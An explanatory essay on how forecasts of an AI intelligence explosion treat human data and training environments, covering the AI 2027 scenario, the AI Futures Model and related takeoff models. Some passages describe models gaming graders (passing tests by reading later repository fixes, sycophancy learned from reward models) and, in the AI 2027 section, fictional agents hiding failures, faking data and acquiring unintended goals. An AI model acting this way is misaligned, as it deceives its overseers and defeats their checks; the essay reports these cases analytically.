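# Human data and training environments in forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion

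## Human data, training environments and how takeoff is forecast

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress keeps getting faster. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines even better than itself. Much of the work on forecasting its speed concerns takeoff, the time from the automation of AI research (or only of its coding) to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters' estimates range from months to decades.

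Forecasts of takeoff differ partly because they treat the material that AI learns from differently. People make much of this material on purpose, by recording themselves at work, rating and correcting a model's answers, and designing tasks for the model to practise on. All of this is called human data. If every better AI needs a fresh supply, an intelligence explosion can go no faster than people can deliver it, but that limit disappears if AI can make a good enough substitute.

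### How a model learns to fix a bug

Companies first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. This gives the model wide knowledge, which further training turns into skill at particular tasks. One method of further training, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe how it works on a coding task.

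To create a bug-fixing task, a person takes a repository, which holds a program's code and the history of its changes, and picks a point in that history at which some of the program's tests fail. The person then writes a prompt asking for a fix. The model gets a copy of the repository inside a simulated computer, called the training environment, where it can read files, edit them and run commands. The task also needs a grader to score each attempt. For a bug fix, the grader is a script that runs the tests and checks that they pass. For an essay or a business report, it might be another model that marks the work against a written rubric.

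The model now makes many attempts at the same task, say 64, and two of them pass. Algorithms such as GRPO train the model by comparing these attempts with one another. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 2/64, or about 0.03. In the simplest version, each attempt counts by its difference from the average, which is about +0.97 for a pass and −0.03 for a failure. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the steps in the passing attempts become more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

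A task is therefore useful only for a limited time. Barber and Denain's interviewees generally wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before a task was worth using, and a lab might drop the task once the model passes about 70% of the time. The faster a model improves, the sooner someone has to make harder tasks.

People supplied a problem and a way to check the answer, but nobody had to show the model how to fix the bug. Checking the answer takes more work than it sounds. For example, a model can pass the tests by looking up later changes in the repository, which contain the real fix. Task builders have to find and close such loopholes, often over many rounds.

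A model can learn from a demonstration without a grader. A programmer fixes a bug and records each step: reading the error message, opening the file, changing the lines and rerunning the test. The model trains on this record, called a trajectory, until it can produce similar steps itself. One good record is enough to train on, so the method suits work that an expert can do easily but nobody knows how to score automatically. Its drawback is that imitation pulls the model towards the level of whoever made the recording, whereas a test can confirm a solution better than any the test's author could have written.

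In practice, labs mix the two methods by reusing successful attempts from a training environment as examples to imitate. These examples are synthetic data, meaning training data produced by AI, but a person may well have designed the underlying task, so the distinction between human and AI-made data is not sharp.

People also give feedback by rating and correcting what a model has done. This helps when a test can't determine which answer is better. For example, two bug fixes may both pass the test while one leaves the program much easier to maintain, and an experienced programmer can say which she prefers. Since no one can rate every answer, labs train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then train the main model to give answers with high predicted ratings. According to the trade publication TDWI (2026), the reward model only approximates human judgment, and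 training reinforces whatever it happens to score highly. People tend to rate agreement well, for example, so models learn to agree with people even when those people are wrong.

### What can run short, and when

"Not enough data" can mean several things. A useful sorting comes from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by Tom Davidson, who credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley:

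- **Quantity:** a lab needs more of what it already has, such as extra coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
- **Quality:** a lab has examples of a skill but needs better ones, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** a lab has no examples of the skill at all. It may own plenty of finished financial models in Excel and not one record of somebody building one.

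The remedies differ too. Better sample efficiency, which means needing fewer examples to learn a skill, eases a shortage of quantity, and there is clearly room to improve it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. But a learner that needs a thousand times fewer examples still needs some. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so better sample efficiency can't help because there is no relevant data to learn from.

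When a data shortage happens matters as much as what kind it is. Forethought's essay divides the future into three periods, the first being the one before AI research is automated. Davidson ends this period when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He finds data shortages plausible during this period. Code is abundant, but there is much less material that demonstrates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. If training on one task carries over poorly to others, companies may have to build environments for most of the varied work that AI research involves, or record their researchers' screens.

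In the next stage, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms and training data while computing power grows slowly. The AI company has a large advantage at this stage because the work its AI must master happens inside the company. It can see where the AI fails and make tasks or demonstrations to fix the weakness. However, AI will be inventing techniques that no human has written about, whereas today's models learned current methods from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code.

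Finally, AI spreads through the rest of the economy and has to learn thousands of specific jobs. The missing data is now about factories, law firms and government offices, and much of it belongs to organisations that may not want to share it.

A lack of records from cement works would not slow a software intelligence explosion, because an AI that designs training algorithms doesn't need to know how a cement works runs, but it could delay the automation of cement works for years. Some disagreements are therefore smaller than they look. Reed's central claim is that a data centre full of automated AI researchers would not quickly learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company, and one could accept that and still expect very rapid progress in AI research. But Reed also told Transformer that the need for data would slow the software explosion itself, because AI research consists of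 many skills that take real experience to learn.

### The loop that forecasts model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the basic mechanism as a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they act like a growing research workforce, which improves software and so builds still better AI systems.

Forecasters often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its training compute and doubles its software efficiency, effective compute rises sixfold. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute barely grows, so nearly all the growth in effective compute has to come from software efficiency.

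*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines software as the algorithms and data that convert compute into capability. This definition is reasonable, but it can obscure the role of data, because gains from better training examples and gains from better algorithms both count as software progress. Anyone who extrapolates the past trend in software is therefore also assuming that training data will keep improving as it has.

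The other basic quantity is the speedup, which is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than with humans alone. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, a company that gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it has a speedup of 5. The speedup covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is well below the gain on any single activity. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI able to make the coding part of research about 100 times faster would speed up overall progress only about fivefold.

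A high speedup does not by itself mean endless progress. An example in AI 2027, the month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, shows this. If human researchers would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, AI with a speedup of 100 would run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. *Takeoff Forecast* is a supplement to that scenario.

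Each improvement in software makes the AI workforce more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. The loop accelerates only if productivity grows faster than the work required. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and that each doubling makes the AI workforce twice as productive. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps getting more productive.

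It is uncertain whether each doubling of the speedup would take less or more time than the one before. In the takeoff model behind AI 2027, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In its successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), each doubling takes 1.2 times as long in the median case, if research taste is the only thing improving.

Taken literally, the accelerating example reaches infinity in four years, because its endless series of doubling times (12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on) adds up to 48 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, though most forecasters use it more loosely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the case is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because the time each round of the loop takes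 must shrink rapidly towards zero. With a fixed delay in every round, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements become. Human data could cause such a delay. If each generation of AI needs training environments that people take three months to build, no round can be shorter than three months.

### Four ways to treat data

Forecasters have dealt with data in four ways. The simplest is to give it no term of its own. The AI Futures Project's model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland, a co-author, thinks this may be too generous, and partly for that reason his own forecast for the automation of coding is later.

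In AI 2027, AI takes over most of the data supply early on. In January 2027, the scenario's fictional company still pays billions of dollars for recordings of people at work. Two months later, it has automated coding and can quickly produce training environments for the skills its AI still lacks.

Davidson treats data as something that slows the explosion, and in his illustration it makes every step take 50% longer. The steps of 12, 9 and 6.75 months in the accelerating example above would become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. Reed treats data as a hard limit on what AI can become inside a data centre. He thinks most of the skills a superintelligence would need have to come from slow and expensive work in the real world, though he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

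| Treatment of data | What the forecaster assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No separate input | Data improves in step with algorithms | AI Futures Project |
| Supplied by AI early | AI makes most of its own training data and environments once it has automated coding | AI 2027 |
| A drag | Shortages lengthen each step, but the steps still get shorter | Forethought |
| A hard limit | Most skills outside coding require data that only real-world use can generate | Reed |

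## Quantitative models with no separate input for data

The main quantitative models of takeoff have two inputs to AI research, labour and computing power, and no separate input for human data. Some modellers count data as part of software progress. Others let training compute grow and assume there will be enough data to train on. Either way, users of these models can't reduce the supply of demonstrations or training environments to see how the forecast changes.

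The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is the most detailed of these models. Its developers are also unusually open about having left data out.

### From coding labour to effective compute

The model follows a leading AI company that uses its staff, AIs and computers to develop better software. Its two most relevant milestones are the automated coder and superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff. To count as superintelligence, an AI must beat the best people by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional. The takeoff is the time between these two milestones.

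The calculation starts with coding labour, which covers everything involved in carrying out an experiment. The model divides this work into many tasks, shared between people and AIs. As AI improves, it can do more of the tasks and gets more efficient at those it already does. But the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI still can't do limit the total. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns. To account for this, the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, so a hundred times as much labour counts as only about ten times as much.

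Coding labour and the computing power set aside for experiments combine into experiment throughput, X, which is the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

X = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour after the square root, and C is experiment compute after a similar discount for diminishing returns. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input matters, and the exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ were 1, a company short of compute could compensate by adding coders. The median value of ρ is −0.155. With any negative ρ, adding coding labour raises throughput only towards a ceiling, because the labour term shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains.

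In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, the model's lead author, put that ceiling at around 15 times the human-only rate. If the ceiling is 15 times, a hundred times as much coding labour doubles throughput, and a million times as much raises it only about fivefold.

Research taste, T, then multiplies throughput:

research effort = T × X

In the model, a company's taste is its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and doubling it doubles what the company gets out of each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the very best has a taste of about 3.7. AI replaces researchers with worse taste than its own, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then follows the AI's upwards.

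Research effort improves software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Here dS/dt is the speed at which software efficiency rises, and β measures how much harder each further gain becomes. If β were zero, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth forever. With a positive β, every tenfold gain in software efficiency takes 10^β times as much accumulated effort. The median β is 0.315, so the company's total research effort to date must roughly double for each tenfold gain.

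Effective compute, E, is defined as before:

E = S × training compute

Higher effective compute means AI that can do more of the coding and has better taste, which closes the loop.

The β term corrects a mistake in the team's earlier timelines model, which was used for AI 2027. In that model, an AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the growth rate of software for as long as the AI was in use, regardless of how few improvements were left to find.

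### When better taste is enough

Lifland expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from research taste, because experiment compute limits how much extra coding can help. The model therefore includes a simple test of whether taste alone could make progress accelerate.

Let m be the payoff from better software, so that a tenfold gain in S multiplies research taste by 10^m. With coding and compute fixed, research effort is proportional to S^m, and dividing the equation for dS/dt by S gives a percentage growth rate for software proportional to S^(m − β). As software improves, this rate rises if m exceeds β and falls if m is smaller.

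At the median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each tenfold gain in software makes taste about 1.8 times better, but the next tenfold gain needs about 2.1 times as much effort as the last, so it takes about 17% longer. Doubling the speedup takes a sixteenfold gain in software, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, as noted earlier.

That is only the median. The developers run the model many times with different parameter values. With Lifland's ranges for those values, m exceeds β in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027's takeoff supplement.

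The developers set β by fitting the model to the history of software progress since the early 2010s. They estimated m from surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones, and from records of how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. Neither parameter comes from an experiment on AI research itself. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, although this matters more than anything else for a fast takeoff.

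Data enters the model through β and m. The past gains that determine β depended on the text, ratings and environments companies obtained. The rate at which AI improved at other skills, which determines m, depended on how much material there was to learn each skill from. If material on research taste is scarcer than material on those skills, m should be lower. A user could lower m by hand, but the model provides no way to work out by how much.

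### What the model predicts for takeoff

With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. In the median run, the gap is about five years.

In some of the runs with a fast takeoff, research taste does not accelerate progress. Training and experiment compute keep growing during the takeoff, unlike in the team's earlier model, and further coding automation contributes a little. In the slowest runs, the intelligence explosion dies out, and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

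Runs in which the automated coder arrives early also tend to have fast takeoffs. The developers specified that quick improvement in coding should usually go with quick improvement in taste, and some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, isn't sure the link is right. He reasons that if the coder comes late, companies will have far more compute by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast. A data shortage that delays the automated coder by two years would also give companies two more years to build data centres.

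### Lifland's allowance for data

The AI Futures Project lists data among the inputs to AI progress that can't keep growing at their present rates for ever. But the simulation includes projections only for computing power and human labour, so data implicitly improves in proportion to algorithms in the model. Lifland says data could be more or less of a bottleneck than that, and guesses that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where companies can't fully rely on synthetic data.

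He makes the correction by judgment. With his parameters, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030, but his own median was mid 2032, about a year and a half later. He made most of this change to account for data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model. He does not say how much of the delay comes from each, but "a bit" suggests that data accounts for only part of it. His worry about unknown mistakes has a precedent. The earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar but more demanding milestone, while he said 2030, which he now thinks looks more right.

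His adjustment to takeoff goes the other way:

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

The main reasons he gives are that AI would also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute. Data is not among his main reasons, either for a faster takeoff or a slower one. He thinks unknown limitations, taken alone, would suggest a slower takeoff, but he finds the reasons to expect a faster one stronger. In the AXRP interview he gave his own median for the whole takeoff as two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

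Allowing for a data shortage before the automated coder but not after it makes sense if the coder solves the shortage, for instance by building the training environments its successors need. If it doesn't, the allowance belongs after the coder instead. Research taste drives the takeoff in this model, and training material is scarcer for taste than for coding, so a shortage would slow progress more after the automated coder than before it.

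Kokotajlo discusses the question in prose rather than through model parameters. He finds it plausible that current AI is limited by poor sample efficiency and by models' inability to keep learning on the job, but he doubts that companies must overcome either limitation before AI research speeds up dramatically. He suggests that larger versions of today's systems, trained on orders of magnitude more varied environments, might automate nearly all of the work, and that a company could compensate for poor sample efficiency by learning from its whole fleet of deployed agents. That may be right, but it would require a great many environments, and the model doesn't include their cost.

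### What changed in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Lifland's median for the automated coder had moved from early 2032 to mid 2030, and his own from late 2029 to mid 2028. Coding agents had improved faster than either of them expected. The move was about as large as the delay Lifland had added in December for data and unknown mistakes combined. Companies had evidently been able to get the training material that the coding agents of early 2026 needed. This is weaker evidence about training material for research taste, which has no test suite to grade it.

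A later update from the AI Futures Project added two ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates the companies' revenue. Lifland repeated his caveat about data, again applying it only to the automated coder's arrival date.

Before the update, software improvements in the model raised the AI's abilities immediately. The model now also simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from an improvement, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A company might also spend months preparing new training environments, which would delay the benefit in the same way, but the model doesn't include that time.

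Lifland meanwhile became more optimistic about taste, after results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. He raised the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of the best researchers over the median from 3.7 to 4. All else equal, these changes would raise m by about 16%, to roughly 0.29. That is still below β, but each doubling of the speedup would take only about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. The model's median is now close enough to the threshold between slowing and accelerating that a modest error in m, from data or anything else, could move it across.

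Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast to the update, worries that real AI research has many more sequential steps than any idealised model. He therefore makes takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his runs. He doesn't mention data, but this allowance comes closer to covering it, because waiting for experts to finish a batch of tasks would be a sequential step.

### Models that start from training compute

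Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used an earlier form of this approach in 2023. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that the second AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his median estimate of the time between them was about three years.

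Davidson estimated how much compute AI would need using a method from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which starts from estimates of the computing done by the human brain. Cotra had assumed steady progress in algorithms and hardware. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a short account of his model, Davidson explains that he replaced this assumption with standard growth models from economics. In these models, progress depends on how much research people and AIs do, and it becomes harder over time. The amount of research increases as AI automates more tasks.

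Davidson defined effective compute as a combination of computing power and the quality of algorithms. The definition doesn't include data, but the model still depends on it, because the computing power a training run uses is roughly proportional to the size of the AI multiplied by the amount of data it processes. To increase training compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands, companies need far larger AIs, far more data, or in practice both. A forecast in which compute grows freely therefore assumes that suitable data grows with it.

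With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI (AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with newer figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So far, the assumption about data has not made the model's forecasts too early.

The research institute Epoch AI published GATE in 2025. Like Davidson's model, it derives a compute requirement from the brain, divides AI research into tasks, and multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. With its median parameters, it predicts AGI in 2034. It also has no separate term for data, which has to keep up with the growth in training. According to the AI Futures Project, neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their models handle well the period after full automation of AI research, the period that matters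 most for an intelligence explosion.

The newest and simplest of these models is a reduced version of the AI Futures Model, published in February 2026 by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It leaves out research taste and keeps human labour, compute, software efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 10% and get through ten times as much. AI's share of tasks rises with effective compute, and software becomes harder to improve at a rate set by β, as in the larger model. In the median forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. Kwa meant the assumptions to be conservative, and leaving out superhuman taste is. But in both models, the share of tasks AI can do depends only on effective compute, whether or not anyone has examples of those tasks to train on.

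### Davidson and Houlden's returns parameter

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) counts data as part of software, which it defines as every source of AI progress other than additional compute. It also lists algorithms, fine-tuning and several other techniques as software.

Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour increases 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less because compute for experiments stays fixed. They put the initial speedup at a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

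The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The median estimate of r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The change in time from one doubling of software to the next also depends on p, which measures the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel. Each doubling takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With the median p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4. These rates apply only at the start, because r declines in the simulation as software approaches its ultimate limits.

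The ratio of m to β plays the same role in the AI Futures Model, and its December median works out to about 0.79. AI 2027's takeoff supplement used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. The three related models therefore differ on the most important question in the forecast, whether the typical case accelerates at all, and data accounts for none of the difference.

Overall, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. They measure these years by the recent rate of total AI progress. Since the simulation holds compute fixed and they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

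They acknowledge that the model doesn't include how AI would generate synthetic data. It extrapolates from research inputs to software outputs and leaves out the steps in between, which they don't think biases the result in a particular direction. But they name one way in which data could make the forecast too fast. The model assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, but companies might have to use a lot of compute to produce high-quality data, which they did not have to do before. On the other hand, new algorithms might use compute more effectively than old ones did.

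Data makes the forecast faster in one place, the estimate of how far software could improve. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning and ask how much better the training could get than what a person learns from in a lifetime. One source of improvement is that an AI could learn from much better material than any person does. They estimate that this, together with improvements to the learning algorithm, could make software between a million and ten million billion times as efficient.

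The weakest point is the measurement of r. The best evidence comes from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure down to 1.2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1 and rest on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs.

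Human data can distort estimates of the return to research on language models. People who write training tasks or record demonstrations are not usually counted as researchers, but the resulting improvement counts as software progress. If companies' spending on such work grew faster than their research staff, part of the measured return to research was a return to buying data. AI researchers could not count on repeating that part unless people or AIs kept supplying the data. The median estimate of r is 1.2, so the acceleration would disappear if r were only a sixth lower.

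### The modellers' defence

Modellers have a good reason to leave out a separate input for data, because all these forecasts extrapolate from past software progress at companies that had to find training data throughout. If researchers lost months waiting for ratings, or spent half a year building environments that turned out to be useless, the measured trend is already slower as a result. A modeller who then subtracts something for data counts the same delays twice.

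Davidson goes further in Forethought's essay, arguing that software progress consists of getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so the explosion doesn't depend on an ever larger supply of examples. Suppose a company needs 1,000 expert demonstrations to teach its AI a skill this year, and better algorithms reduce that to 500 next year. The same experts can then teach twice as many skills.

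This addresses a shortage in the amount of data, but not gaps in what the data covers. It also depends on past efficiency gains having come from better algorithms, but some may have come from better data.

The argument about double counting is limited because a historical trend reflects a bottleneck only as severe as it was during that period. For years, AI companies added researchers, computers and training data together. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour might grow a thousandfold while the number of human experts who make training data hardly changes, which has no historical precedent.

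In the AI Futures Project's later update, Halstead makes this point about a different obstacle. He suspects that AI's unreliable judgment and imperfect alignment may hold back automated coding. He says the measured trend in coding speed should already reflect that. But if judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, and skill can't make up for them, the trend could slow once they become the main constraint. The same reasoning applies to data, with human demonstrations in place of good judgment.

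The team has left out an input before. The timelines model behind AI 2027 counted labour as the only input to software progress, with no term for experiment compute. The same defence could have been made then, since every past improvement in software had needed experiments and the trend included them. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute as a separate input, its median date for a superhuman coder became about a year later. The trend had been accurate about the past, but it was no guide to what would happen when labour multiplied and the supply of chips did not.

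Data may not need to be a separate input in the way that compute does. AI labour alone can't produce chips, but an AI can already write a coding task and its tests. If AI can also create the tasks and tests needed to train research taste, data will grow with AI labour, and leaving it out of the models will matter little. If that work still needs people, the models forecast too fast a takeoff.

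## How scenario forecasts portray paid experts and AI-made training data

A mathematical model of takeoff can fold the supply of training data into a parameter. A scenario, meaning a forecast written as a dated story, has to be more specific because it must describe what an AI company's staff and AIs do each month. AI 2027 covers who makes the training data in only a few paragraphs, but it has AI take over from paid experts within about two months of the story.

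### The handover in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which numbers its models from Agent-0 upwards. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. A footnote gives three reasons: OpenBrain made research skills a priority, it could train on its own large codebases, and code is easy to score automatically. OpenBrain's programmers had written those codebases as part of their jobs, so the company didn't need to commission them.

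At this stage, OpenBrain uses synthetic data to fix Agent-1's weaknesses. If the model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates extra examples in those languages. It also creates a course to teach the model to use the messaging program Slack. People still rate some of Agent-1's answers, and it often tells them what they want to hear. In a few staged tests, it hides evidence that it failed a task to get a better rating.

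In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 on data from three sources. The first is a large amount of synthetic data, which OpenBrain filters for quality. AI 2027 gives the example of rejection sampling, in which the company trains only on a model's successful attempts. This provides demonstrations without a paid demonstrator, but only of tasks the model can already do occasionally.

OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks. The scenario's estimate is about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, which comes to $4 billion, or a tenth of what OpenBrain spent on computing in 2026. The company probably still needs these workers because rejection sampling keeps only successful attempts, and a model may never succeed on a project with hundreds of steps.

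The rest comes from reinforcement learning on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Agent-2 never finishes training, because each day OpenBrain trains it on data that the previous day's version generated.

By March, three huge datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are producing synthetic data, while another two update the model's weights. The paid demonstrators have disappeared from the story and don't return before it splits into its two endings. OpenBrain doesn't announce that it has stopped paying them, and nobody finds that the AI's data is better than their recordings.

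One replacement for them is iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain gets better work out of a model by giving it more resources, for example more time to think, tools or other AIs to consult. In the distillation step, the company trains a new version to reach the same result quickly. It then repeats both steps with the new version. Suppose a model needs an hour to notice that an experiment is badly designed. After training on many such hours, it might notice within a minute and could spend the rest of the hour on something harder.

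The amplified attempts produce records of research, each labelled as a success or a failure. An expert would otherwise have to supply those labels. The technique has worked for years on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, models can by this point judge less clear-cut things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough that the technique can improve many other skills.

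The resulting model, Agent-3, automates coding, so OpenBrain can quickly build training environments for the skills it still lacks. An earlier environment gave the model some chips and instructions for experiments, and scored it as if it were a machine learning engineer. The new kind gives a thousand copies of the model a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and scores them on how impressive their progress is.

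These environments have to teach research taste, which lags behind coding in the story because feedback is slower and there is less data. In January, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better taste. In June, most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully, but removing all the staff would still halve the speed of research, partly because the best researchers' taste and planning have been hard to copy.

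The best researchers thus remain valuable for months after the demonstrators have gone. During those months, they give AIs high-level feedback on research, and each correction could serve as a training example for taste. The scenario doesn't describe OpenBrain training on this feedback, though doing so would take little extra effort and examples of taste are the scarcest training material in the story.

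Agent-4, which appears in September, is better at AI research than any person. Better algorithms and new training environments let it learn more from the same data. The scenario gives an efficiency figure only for compute, and Agent-4 still needs about 4,000 times as much of it as a human brain. It trains partly on real AI research but mostly in simulations, where its copies staff large virtual companies that work through long tasks. People no longer perform the tasks, and copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 do most of the scoring.

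### Graders that models can fool

A superhuman coder can write the software for a research environment, but this handover also requires a grader that can decide which research is impressive, and how that grader works is left unexplained. The scenario depends on AI becoming a good judge of research at about the same time as it becomes a superhuman coder.

Elsewhere in the story, AI judges do badly. Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make weak experimental results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. The training process can distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest on just a fairly narrow range of questions with checkable answers. As a result, Agent-4 ends up with goals that OpenBrain never intended. An environment that rewards impressive research would also reward the statistical tricks, unless its grader could detect them.

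AI graders could be good at judging research but bad at judging honesty because research results can be checked by experiment. If a model reports that a new training method saves 10% of the compute, another AI can run the method again and measure the saving, but no one can check a model's intentions this way. By June OpenBrain is spending a quarter of its compute on experiments, which would allow many such checks. However, they take time and chips, and some research directions produce results only after a long series of experiments. Slow feedback was one reason research taste lagged.

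The problem is worse outside AI research. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, points out that nearly everything in it happens inside the lab. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain's AI is superintelligent, so it must have become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy with little chance to run a business. Waymo, by contrast, discovered a problem through real-world use that presumably nobody would have put in a simulation. It rented a San Francisco parking lot for its idle self-driving cars and didn't learn that they would honk at one another until many of them crowded in at night.

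According to Second Thoughts, Lifland answers that large coding projects already require fuzzy judgment, such as deciding how to approach the work or noticing that an approach is failing. An AI that acquires this judgment while learning to program could use it in more subjective jobs. If he is right, OpenBrain needs far fewer biologists and managers to make training data. Otherwise, the company has to obtain separate data for each kind of work.

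### Other accounts of the same years

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known scenario before AI 2027, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worried about a different shortage. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, but warned that companies were running out of internet text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a large public archive of the web came to about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point.

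Aschenbrenner expected companies to get past this "data wall" through synthetic data, reinforcement learning and self-play. He compared the problem to training AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated expert human games and then played millions against itself. Language models had done the imitation, and researchers now needed an equivalent of the self-play. He admitted that this made his forecast much less certain. His list of what could slow an intelligence explosion after AI research is automated includes scarce compute for experiments, tasks that AI still can't do and ideas that get harder to find, but not paid experts or training environments.

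Events since then have mostly supported him about text. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved through further training alone, especially reinforcement learning. Those gains required more tasks but no more text, so the shortage shifted to tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that early training had the whole internet to draw on, whereas companies must build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, often with a lot of paid labour.

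The main scenario of 2026, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends that governments slow AI development but does not predict that they will. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI companies then advance under joint supervision, pause in the mid-2030s when their AIs are about as capable as the greatest human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040.

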